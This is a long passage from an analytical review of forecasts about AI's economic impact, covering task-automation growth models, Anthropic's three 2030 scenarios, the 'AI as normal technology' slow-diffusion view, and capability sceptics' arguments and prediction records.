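Jones and Tonetti attribute roughly one third of American GDP to cognitive labour. If AI did all of that work at no cost within ten years, growth would be 6 to 8 percentage points above normal while the change lasted. The bottom row shows the hundredfold rise that some supporters of explosive growth consider possible. Bottlenecks therefore allow explosive growth only if AI quickly takes over nearly everything, including manual work.

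The formula simplifies a good deal:

- No task is really free, because AI needs chips and electricity.
- The share *s* measures spending, so automating half the items on a list of job tasks is not the same thing.
- Accountants cannot become nurses overnight.
- One value of *σ* covers every pair of tasks, though some are surely easier to swap than others.
- The economy adds no new capital, tasks or inventions along the way.

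The last of these assumptions makes the formula's growth estimate too low, while assuming that tasks are free and career changes are instant makes it too high. The growth stops once the change is complete, so the result is a one-time rise rather than permanently faster growth, unless automation keeps spreading.

Economists don't know the value of *σ* well, and it matters a great deal. At 0.75, making half of all tasks free would multiply output by 16. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that estimates fall on both sides of one. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and cite the history of computing as evidence for a low value. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to information technology has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other work, firms would probably have spent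 a growing share of their income on it.

*If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* (Harford, 2025) describes the same pattern over a longer period. Farming, manufacturing and calculation each became vastly more productive, and spending moved to health care, education and restaurant meals. If farming productivity doubled tomorrow, GDP would barely change.

### What past automation suggests

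Jones and Tonetti also use history to estimate how much growth has come from automation. In their model, a firm gives a task to a machine once the machine becomes cheaper than a worker. At that moment the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task while people mostly don't. They suggest that a college graduate today, working without a computer, is probably not much better at writing essays than a graduate in 1950 was.

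They estimate that machines in American private business improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs. They also calculate that if machines had improved just as fast but had taken over no more tasks after 1950, at least 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened, because the tasks that people still did would have held the economy back.

The 87% figure is shaky. To find out which tasks machines did in each decade, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool to list the tasks and estimate how automated each one was. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, their lower bound on the machines' lead shrinks from 3.6 points a year to 0.1, which is too small to support the result. The figure also depends on *σ*. With *σ* at 0.1 the lost growth is 57%, and at 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. Jones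 and Tonetti call the paper preliminary.

Jones and Tonetti also project their model forward, letting automation speed up research as well as production. In one version, AI continues the historical pattern. Growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would have been with constant growth. In the other, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which is 0.5% a year in the model.

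They regard the two projections as extremes. The fast one already looks too fast because it starts with growth of 4.2%, about double the actual rate. Even so, it shows that weak links can delay an explosion without preventing it. The projections differ in how quickly machines improve, and history is not enough to determine that rate for AI.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas agree that double-digit growth is possible in theory, and say an ordinary textbook model can produce it with reasonable-looking numbers. But they object that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice.

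AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely explosive growth is science fiction* quotes the economist Matt Clancy, who points out that ten years of 20% growth would compress about 90 years of progress into a decade, enough to get from covered wagons to rockets. He also doubts that growth models can extrapolate so far beyond experience, which is a reason to distrust confident forecasts from either side.

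The first assumption on their list is that automation will be fast and economy-wide. Moll and Imas expect long and variable lags between advances in AI capabilities and their effect on GDP. Supporters can answer that faster growth may not require automating the whole economy, since growth in GATE speeds up long before full automation. But GATE includes no lags, so it is not evidence that the lags are short.

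Explosive growth would also require people to keep spending heavily on what AI automates. GDP growth is an average across sectors, weighted by spending. A sector growing by 40% a year adds 10 percentage points to GDP growth if it receives 25% of spending, but only 2 if falling prices shrink its share to 5%. Moll and Imas list several things that could absorb the rest of the spending, including messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and "relational" goods, which people value partly because a person provides them.

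Imas, Director of AGI Economics at Google DeepMind, said in *Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that people are naturally scarce, so the services they provide one another (relational goods) would stay scarce after machines had made most other things plentiful. Patel doubted that these services could ever be a big part of an economy in which machines build factories and do research. His doubt has some merit, because investment counts as spending too. If the owners of machines put most of their income into more machines, automated sectors could keep a large share of GDP.

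Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* replies more generally that "digital workers" would remove labour as a bottleneck. This is a good answer for office work, but a weaker one for land, minerals and physical jobs that robots cannot yet do.

Someone also has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. If AI takes people's jobs, they will have less to spend, and firms may not expand. But everything the economy produces is somebody's income, so if wages shrink, profits grow, and the owners can spend or invest them. The risk is that they do neither for some years. The Korea Times puts the cost of the AI buildout at $2.4 trillion, which is already large but still far below the optimal investment in GATE.

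The condition that AI must not cause economically destructive cyber incidents is probably the weakest of the five as an argument about growth rates. One incident that permanently removed 5% of output would lower average growth over 15 years by only about a third of a percentage point. Repeated incidents would do more harm, especially if companies responded by keeping AI away from important systems.

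Finally, Moll and Imas say that double-digit growth would require AI to make technology grow explosively by automating research. It isn't obvious that this is necessary, because full automation could produce such growth without any new inventions. Faster research would matter more if automation stalled partway, because adding machines would then not be enough and better technology would have to supply the rest of the growth.

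Requiring all five conditions to hold makes the argument sound stronger than it may be. If each had a 60% chance and they were independent, the chance of all five would be 8%. But they are probably related, because AI that could automate most work quickly would presumably also be good at research and at defending computer networks. And if explosive technology growth is unnecessary, it should not be on the list. The spending condition is probably the most important, because its failure could hold growth down even if AI did everything its developers hope for in the sectors it reached.

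### Anthropic's three scenarios

The $44 trillion figure that Jack Clark gave in Bangkok comes from the model by Korinek and colleagues. They extend Acemoglu's approach to large changes, set *σ* at 0.5, and add capital, research and unemployment. The scenarios differ mainly in how much work AI can do, how often people use it and how much it helps.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
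| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labour tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Occasions on which it does them | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all labour tasks AI performs | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
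| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

All three scenarios start from the 1.4% of labour tasks that AI performed in mid-2026. Over the next three and a half years, that share roughly triples in the modest scenario and grows more than twentyfold in the extreme one.

In the extreme scenario in Anthropic's technical paper, AI could do about 80% of cognitive work by 2030 but actually does about half, and it does nine tenths of that half without a worker. This is less than Anthropic's public summary can suggest, which is that AI does nearly all knowledge work. Pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5% lower than it would be without AI, while pay in other jobs is 33.6% higher because those workers are now the scarce ones.

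Total factor productivity accounts for less than half of the 32% GDP gain in the extreme scenario. It rises by 13.4%, and most of the remaining gain comes from a 56% larger capital stock. Nobody has measured how readily investors would supply that much capital for AI. If they supply it less readily than Korinek and colleagues assume, the GDP gain falls to 21%, and if they supply any amount at today's return, it rises to 43%.

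The model leaves out advances in robotics, which is largely why it stops at 2030. It also leaves out financial crises, policy responses, catastrophes, the boost to demand from building data centres, and the possibility that people who lose their jobs spend less and so put others out of work. Robots would probably raise the growth figures, and falling demand or a crash would lower them. The research effect is small in all three scenarios, and the paper describes it as likely a lower bound.

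Korinek and colleagues say that the three scenarios are not predictions and that nobody can yet rule any of them out. They attach no probabilities. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, some of the outside economists who reviewed a draft thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Others thought the modest one understated what the data already show.

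Anthropic, which sells AI, published the work through its own institute. Clark provided direction throughout the project, the estimate of current use relies partly on data from Claude, and the researchers used Claude as a research and writing assistant. Large growth figures are useful to a company that needs investors, although a scenario with 12% unemployment is poor publicity. Acemoglu and Moll commented on a draft, but Anthropic did not ask reviewers to endorse the conclusions. The inputs are public and anyone can change them, so the company's financial interest matters less for the arithmetic than for which scenario its executives choose to quote.

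### Where this view parts from GATE

The two models give fairly similar growth rates at similar levels of automation. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI does about 27% of labour tasks without a worker, and the economy grows by 15%. In GATE, automating 30% of tasks can raise growth above 20%, while the more cautious version that Potlogea and Ho tried gives 12% growth at 40% automation. The elasticities are also close, at about 0.6 in GATE and 0.5 in the Anthropic model. If half of all tasks became free, the bottleneck formula would multiply output by 5.7 with GATE's elasticity and by 4 with the Anthropic model's.

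Other inputs account for more of the disagreement. In GATE, a task counts as automated as soon as AI can do it, but in the Anthropic model people use AI on only 20 to 60% of the occasions when it could help. In GATE, investors also spend whatever amount would be best for the economy, while in the Anthropic model extra capital gets more expensive as demand for it grows.

The third is physical work, and it matters most in the long run. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI can only ever affect the 62% of American labour tasks that are cognitive, whereas automation in GATE can continue until nothing is left for people to do. If AI took over most office work by the early 2030s, both models would show a period of very fast growth. Growth would then fall in Korinek and colleagues' model, because construction, care and other physical work would limit it, but would keep rising in GATE.

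## The case that AI will spread slowly, like earlier technologies

GATE and the Anthropic model differ in how fully people will use AI for the work it can do. Supporters of the slow-diffusion view expect use to take decades to catch up with what AI can do.

The best-known statement of the view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton University computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. By "normal" they mean that AI will change society in the way that earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet, did. They do not mean that AI is unimportant. In a September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they write that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title, except that it would not have signalled their disagreement with people who treat AI as a unique case.

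### Four stages

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from research to social change into four stages. The examples in the table come from the slides for Narayanan's talk *AI as Normal Technology*.

| Stage | Example | What limits its speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | A large language model | Unsolved research problems |
| Products | A code editor with AI built in | The engineering that makes a model dependable in a particular job |
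| Early adoption | People making simple apps with AI | The time people need to learn a tool and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Changes to organisations, laws and norms, which often need many people to agree |

Better models do little to speed up the last stage. Narayanan and Kapoor's example is air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the harm from the delay is obvious. They also find that AI often speeds up the parts of a job that earlier software had already made fast, while regulation or another outside constraint holds up the rest. They argue that in law and science, competition can absorb the gains. For example, if both sides in a lawsuit can draft documents twice as fast, they may file twice as many.

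The stages also feed back into one another. *Lab vs. Life* points out that progress in the normal-technology account comes from loops between research and real use, whereas in *AI 2027* a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. If AI needs workplace experience to improve, slow adoption will hold back its capabilities as well as its effects. If it doesn't, its capabilities could advance quickly while workplaces change little.

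Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can deploy a new model to hundreds of millions of people in a day, but diffusion depends on what people do with it. They give the example of ChatGPT's "thinking" models, which reason through a problem before answering. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day. But use rose dramatically once OpenAI made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, so one change to the product removed a barrier that could have been mistaken for people's slowness to change their habits.

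### Why hospitals are careful

Narayanan and Kapoor expect the slowest adoption in fields where mistakes can kill. The Epic Sepsis Model, an older kind of AI that comes with widely used medical-records software, illustrates the reason. It warns hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection for which early treatment matters a great deal. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024) describes a test in which researchers gave the model only data from before patients had received tests or treatment, and it was no more accurate than a coin toss. The model had probably been picking up signs that a doctor already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a blood test, so it could score well overall and still be useless when a warning would have helped.

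To find such a flaw, a hospital has to test the tool on its own patients, following events in the order they happen, which takes time. But this tool was already in wide use when the researchers tested it, so safety-critical fields can adopt a tool quickly if it comes with software they already have.

Doctors seem to be more careful with general chatbots. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which most American doctors said they used AI, often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% used it for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Professional codes and the liability and device rules that hold back AI in medical imaging all discourage doctors from handing decisions to AI.

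### How factories learned to use electricity

Supporters of the slow-diffusion view often cite the electrification of factories, which the economic historian Paul David described in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a nineteenth-century factory, one large steam engine or waterwheel usually turned long shafts that ran under the ceilings, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Machines had to stand where the shafts could reach them, and many factories had several storeys because that kept the shafts short. The whole system turned even if only a few machines were in use, and a fault in it could stop every machine.

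Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Many factories that switched to electricity over the next few decades replaced the steam engine with one or more large motors and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some energy but left the work much as it was.

The larger gains came when factory owners gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, move into lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But an owner generally needed a new factory to get all these benefits, and the old one was often still making money. The industries that changed fastest tended to be growing ones that had to build new factories anyway.

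Electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and a little over half by 1920. Manufacturing productivity grew about five percentage points a year faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade, and David linked roughly half of that acceleration to the spread of motors. These gains therefore came about 40 years after Edison's power station opened. Coyle (2024) similarly concludes from history in general that new technology rarely raises living standards at once and often causes profound disruption.

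It's not clear how much of the 40-year delay would apply to AI. Some of it came from the long life of buildings, whereas a law firm can use a chatbot in its existing office. But engineers and managers also had to work out how to design a factory around motors, and companies now face a similar problem with AI. Nobody knows how much of the delay each cause accounts for. If buildings account for most of it, AI should spread considerably faster than electricity did.

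### The productivity J-curve

Official statistics can make the wait for productivity gains from a new technology look worse than it is. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises.

Suppose a company moves 10 of its 100 workers from serving customers to reorganising the business around AI. Sales fall by 10% while total hours stay the same, so measured productivity also falls by 10%. The ten workers are producing something valuable, but statisticians mostly don't count a better-organised company as output, as they would a new machine. Later the ten go back to their old jobs and sales rise to 15% above the original level. The statistics now overstate the company's efficiency, because they include the extra sales but not the earlier investment that is producing them.

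For the whole economy, the error in measured productivity growth is roughly

true growth − measured growth ≈ *n* × *g*ₙ − *k* × *g*ₖ

Here *n* is uncounted investment as a share of output, and *g*ₙ is its growth rate. The results of past investment of this kind build up into a stock of uncounted capital, which earns a share *k* of income and grows at the rate *g*ₖ. With some invented numbers:

| | *n* | *g*ₙ | *k* | *g*ₖ | Error in official growth |
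| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 2% | 30% | 1% | 20% | 0.4 points too low |
| Late | 3% | 2% | 4% | 8% | about 0.3 points too high |

Companies at first increase their investment rapidly and see little return, then collect the returns once investment levels off. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied the method to computer hardware and software, and estimated that American total factor productivity was 15.9% higher at the end of 2017 than official figures showed.

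The J-curve explains why weak productivity figures do not rule out a large effect later, but it can't show that one is coming, because a technology that never raised productivity would also start with a dip. Evidence that companies are reorganising to use AI would be more informative than the dip.

### A technology like print or markets

Electricity may be the wrong comparison for software that works with language. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans, *Science*, 2025) instead compares large models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. The four researchers work in political science, psychology, statistics and sociology.

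A cultural technology, such as a library, lets people use what others have learned. A social technology, such as market prices, condenses information so that large numbers of people can coordinate. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers use less of it, even if they have never heard of the mine. Large models do both by compressing an enormous body of writing into a form that people can question and rework. On this account, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is getting help from thousands of earlier applicants.

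Any such summary leaves things out, and some people gain from what it omits. Farrell and Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the example of nineteenth-century Chicago, which sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers could trade without inspecting every load. But the owners of the grain elevators could mix poor grain with just enough good grain to sell it all at the higher grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain felt cheated. Large models have a comparable weakness, because they are most accurate in common situations and least accurate in rare or new ones. They could therefore serve small groups badly, or make culture more uniform.

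AI's effects could still be large on this view. Farrell and colleagues credit print with an important role in the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, which suggests looking for AI's effects in politics, knowledge and institutions as well as in GDP. Farrell's *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025) also gives a different reason for slow adoption, which is that people have to fight over which changes should happen and who should benefit. Print eventually got editors, peer review and libel law, but only because people worked for them.

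Farrell and colleagues also claim that large models are fundamentally different from intelligent agents and that making them bigger won't change this. This claim has held up less well than the rest of their argument. METR has found that models can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person hours. One can still argue that such a model has no aims of its own, but that may not matter to an employer deciding whether to hire a programmer.

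### Gradual but not ordinary

Many critics accept that AI will spread gradually but deny that this makes it normal. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply published in 2026, argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions adopting AI and reveals little about the technology itself. It adds that earlier inventions helped people think, whereas AI can do some of the thinking itself. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* argues that "normal" is the wrong word if Narayanan and Kapoor expect something close to AGI within a few decades.

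Narayanan and Kapoor reply that their claim is about how technology affects society. They argue that AI's benefits and harms arise when people put it to use, so people can shape those effects at that point, however fast the models improve. They call this a very weak claim and say many readers will find it almost tautological. That makes it easy to defend but hard to test, since AI could remake the economy by 2050 without contradicting it.

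The two sides disagree less about timing than the titles of their papers suggest. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. That concedes much of the case against transformation within a decade, but the two sides still disagree about what happens afterwards.

### Software that does its own adapting

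AI can help companies adopt it by writing the code that connects it to their records, drafting the compliance documents and training the staff, whereas an electric motor could not design the factory around it. If AI does enough of this work, the history of earlier technologies may be a poor guide to how fast it will spread. According to *AI is Not Normal Technology*, engineers at some software companies now write very little code by hand, and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, wrote about 90% of its own code.

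Narayanan and Kapoor answer that many of the limits on AI lie outside the software, so AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. Farrell and Shalizi develop this point for government, where an agency often has to choose between goals that have no common measure. In the Second World War, for example, the American War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones. An AI system can propose a balance, but people have no agreed score for judging it, and those with conflicting interests still have to accept the result. Farrell and Shalizi also quote a 2026 piece in which Narayanan writes that "almost everything" about a similar "naive mental model" of AI in organisations is wrong.

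This reply works better for governments and hospitals than for new companies. A start-up can organise itself around AI from its first day, much as growing industries built new factories around the electric motor, and then take customers from older rivals that are still deciding how to use AI. Start-ups cannot do this where licences or long contracts keep newcomers out.

Narayanan and Kapoor used to dismiss the feeling that AI is spreading unusually fast as a cognitive bias. They now accept that instant deployment has removed a delay that gave people time to adjust, and has probably made diffusion slightly faster. They also admit that their whole thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which it speeds up the research that makes better AI.

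### Choosing the comparison

Electricity took about 40 years to bring major benefits, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* compares AI instead with search engines, social media and smartphones, which spread within years. Like AI, these technologies reached people through existing networks and devices, so in that respect they are a better comparison than electricity. But they are a worse comparison where using AI requires a company to reorganise, because a person can start using a search engine without that.

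Krugman considers electrification a good comparison but thinks two other episodes deserve equal weight. One is the productivity boom after the Second World War, which happened without radical new technologies. The other is the computer-driven boom that began in the 1990s and faded disappointingly early. The computer boom suggests that a long wait would be followed by about ten good years, rather than the large reward people would expect from electrification alone.

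Shenk estimates that electrification took 40 years to spread and computers took 20. Two cases can't establish that each new technology spreads twice as fast as the last, and the start and end dates are loosely chosen in both. If the pattern did hold, AI would take ten years, which would fit the rapid-transformation view.

The law professor Paul Ohm, writing in Jotwell in June 2026, argues that those who expect AI to be unlike every earlier technology should have to prove it. That is a sensible starting point, given how many technologies people have called unprecedented. But it isn't enough on its own, because an observer in 1780 who reasoned the same way would have expected nothing on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

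### The record of long-range forecasts

Railways, steam and computers all aroused hopes and fears as far-reaching as those about AI, according to the IMF (2025). *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the modern forecasts back to the historian Henry Adams, who noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and proposed a general law of acceleration. He later extended it to human thought and predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

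Later enthusiasts based their predictions on computer chips instead of coal. In 1993 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence. That deadline passed in 2023. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge in the mid-2040s. He accepts that progress in each technology eventually levels off, but argues that a faster-improving technology always replaces it. Fisher and Severini argue that predictions like these rest less on technical knowledge than on beliefs about how history works, and that anyone who calls the outcome inevitable needs very strong arguments to support the claim.

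Doubters have also made bad predictions. In 1968 the chess master David Levy bet that no computer would beat him within ten years, and he won. But in 1996 he predicted that the world champion, Garry Kasparov, would beat IBM's Deep Blue 6–0. Kasparov won only 4–2, and lost the rematch a year later. In 1998 Krugman predicted that the internet would affect the economy no more than the fax machine had. These famous cases don't show which side is wrong more often, because people remember spectacular mistakes better than dull successes.

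Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI is Not Normal Technology* says these predictions are already false or soon will be. The prediction about persuasion is narrower than it sounds, because an AI can win debates without persuading anyone to act against their own interests.

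Forecasts of the technology itself may be more reliable than forecasts of its effects. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say his predictions about society mostly pointed in the wrong direction, which Kokotajlo has conceded. This is only one forecaster's record, but it is what we would expect if the effects depend on choices people have yet to make. For the same reason, Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045, though they do say that 2027 will look much like 2025.

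## The case that the systems themselves fall short

Capability sceptics doubt that AI can do everything its makers claim, whereas the slow-diffusion view could be right even if it already could. The sceptics disagree about what is missing, and two of the best known expect machines to match human intelligence eventually, by a different route.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, thinks neural networks are too unreliable on their own. Neural networks are the programs behind today's chatbots, and they learn from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026) recounts that in March 2022 Marcus argued this approach was "hitting a wall" and that developers should combine it with symbolic AI, which is closer to ordinary programming. Futurism reports that he also doubts AI will take people's jobs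 any time soon.

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, accepts the networks but objects to training them on text alone. He thinks machines also need to learn how the world behaves by observing it.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, argues in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, June 2026) that the usual tests are too poor to show what these systems can do. Her main concern is the evidence, and she does not deny that AI could transform society.

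Linguist Emily Bender and sociologist Alex Hanna go furthest, arguing in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that language models string words together without meaning anything by them, and that readers supply the meaning. They also call "AI" a marketing term that covers different technologies and helps companies justify replacing people or paying them less.

### Five small kiwis

Mitchell gives the example of a school arithmetic problem. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 190 kiwis (44 + 58 + 88), because the small ones still count. A model that subtracts the five gets 185.

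*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a paper by researchers at Apple, found that adding one irrelevant clause to school maths problems could lower a model's accuracy by up to 65%. GPT-4o, the strongest model they tested, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*. The Apple researchers suggested that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data. This may lead models to use irrelevant numbers, since the numbers in school maths problems are usually needed for the answer.

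Later tests show the same weakness in newer models, though reasoning (or "thinking") models do better. In *DAGGER* (2026), which used sums in Bangla, one small model's score fell from 53.7% to 13.0%, while reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text per sum. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 lost about 20% with two irrelevant details added to a sum.

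*A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math* (2026) examined which additions to a word problem lower a model's score. Extra words without a number made no detectable difference. A filler clause containing a number lowered scores by 5 to 7 points, and a clause that seemed relevant to the calculation lowered them by about 10.

None of this shows that the strongest models of late 2026 would get Oliver's kiwis wrong. The Bangla tests used much weaker models, in a language with less training text than English. Apple didn't release its questions that contained irrelevant details, so later researchers had to write their own, and their percentages are not strictly comparable with Apple's. The 65% figure is for models from 2024, and critics shouldn't quote it as if it described current ones.

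Mitchell's broader argument doesn't depend on kiwis. She gives several other reasons why a score can mislead:

- **The model may have seen the answers.** GPT-4 did very well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.
- **It may be right for the wrong reason.** A network that classified skin lesions had partly learned to look for rulers, which appeared more often in photographs of malignant lesions. This is much like the sepsis tool that picked up doctors' suspicions.
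- **The test may assume a human.** A person who passes the bar exam can probably do other legal work, but that inference assumes the person has not memorised thousands of books.

Memorisation can't explain a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, because there was no earlier proof to memorise. It also poorly explains how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, learned to play unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra needed fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels.

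But those games have fixed rules and a definite end, and ARC Prize, which runs the test, warns that mastering them is no proof of AGI. Success in them therefore doesn't answer Mitchell's objection that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks. Whoever does the job also has to see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change.

### Models of the world

A world model is an internal picture of how things work that lets a system predict what will happen next, or what would happen if it acted differently. In 2022 LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a system trained on language alone would never come close to human intelligence, even if trained until the heat death of the universe.

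Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in 2023 that a program that predicts people's words well enough has to learn about the world, including people's hopes and motives, because people write about a coherent world. The weak point is "well enough", since a program can often predict the next word from surface patterns. Sutskever himself said in 2025 that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

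Mitchell infers from the models' strange mistakes that any world models they have are unlike ours. That seems right, but it doesn't mean they have none, and an unfamiliar kind of world model could still be useful.

Astra's results are awkward for both sides. ARC Prize found that while playing a game, Astra wrote itself a compact set of symbols recording the state of the game and what each control did. Marcus (2026), who has campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, calls this "extraordinarily vindicating" in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*. He adds that the key question is how robust the ability is. So a system that grew out of a language model can build a world model, at least of a small game, but it does so with the kind of symbols Marcus said it would need.

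LeCun and Browning's claim may still be true despite this, because it is about training on language alone. But developers now also train models on human feedback and on hard problems, and the more they add, the less the claim applies to the systems that companies sell.

### Small errors over many steps

Suppose an AI system gets each step of a job right with probability *p*, and one wrong step ruins the job. If the steps are independent, its chance of getting all *n* steps right is *p*ⁿ. At 99% per step, it succeeds at a 100-step job about 37% of the time.

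LeCun has argued that a language model's long answers are almost certain to go wrong if nothing brings them back on course. The model writes one word, or piece of a word, at a time, and each piece has some chance of leading the answer astray.

The calculation is correct, but its assumptions are too pessimistic. If the system notices and repairs a share *c* of its errors, only (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*) of the steps do lasting damage, and the chance of success becomes

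(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*))ⁿ

| Errors repaired, at 99% success per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 61% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 37% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

Correcting nine out of ten errors does as much good as making a tenth as many. Errors may also cluster in a few jobs. A model that got every step wrong in one job out of a hundred and every step right in the others would average 99% accuracy per step and finish 99% of its jobs.

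A system's ability to repair its errors depends mostly on how easy they are to notice. Mathematics is the best case, because a proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow and the model can try again. Without such checks, a proof of 17 million lines would be hopeless. Office work rarely has checks as strict. Infobae's columnist, who builds AI systems for companies, writes that until 2025 a model left alone for ten steps would lose its way, and might declare a job finished without checking or forget the middle of a long one.

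Builders now deal with such failures partly through the harness, the ordinary software around a model that carries out the model's requests and controls what information it sees. Sometimes a person still has to check the work. The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, that GPT-5.6 had moved his old playlists from iTunes to Spotify at his request, but that he had to watch over it for three hours.

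The compounding argument therefore does not prove that AI cannot do long jobs. It is still a fair warning about work in which a mistake looks just like a correct step, especially if the model checks its own work and repeats the misunderstanding that caused the mistake.

### Who profits from the forecasts

On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived with Astra, which OpenAI had trained on Nvidia's chips. Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to say so. Huang plainly did, since Nvidia had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion. According to Roytburg, Huang had declared AGI twice before. In March he had defined it as the ability to create a billion-dollar company, a test his September post did not mention.

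Bender and Hanna are also suspicious of warnings of catastrophe, because a product that might end the world sounds powerful. Marcus thinks much of the alarm about jobs is propaganda too.

A motive for making a claim is a good reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't refute that evidence. Anthropic gains from the Riemann proof, but the proof still passed its machine checks. Critics have interests too. Marcus sells books and had 50,000 newsletter subscribers at the end of 2024, and LeCun has founded a company to pursue his rival approach. Motives matter most for claims that nobody can check yet, including most forecasts of economic growth.

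Investors' expectations are useful evidence because investors lose money if they are wrong. Halperin's rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth should add about one point to real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. Real rates have risen three to four points since 2021, and he attributes only some of that to spending on AI. He also cites a paper by the MIT economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than a tenth of a point on average around major model releases. Investors evidently don't expect explosive growth soon, though they can be wrong.

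### What the sceptics predicted

Marcus has published more predictions with dates attached than the others, so he has had more chances to be wrong. He reviewed his earlier forecasts and made new ones in *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, and did the same a year later in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*.

| Prediction | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| LeCun, 2022: text will not teach a model that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table | Failed by 2023 |
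| Marcus, 2022: deep learning is hitting a wall | Disputed |
| Marcus, before 2025: OpenAI may not get another big funding round | Failed; he says he was "flat out wrong" about investors |
| Marcus, for 2025: no AGI | Held |
| Marcus, for 2025: AI agents will be far from reliable, except perhaps in narrow uses | Held, by his own count |
| Marcus, for 2025: AI will replace few if any radiologists | Held; Mitchell says it had replaced none by June 2026 |
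| Marcus, for 2026: people will look back on 2025 as the peak of the bubble | Doubtful, since Nvidia's revenue has doubled in a year |

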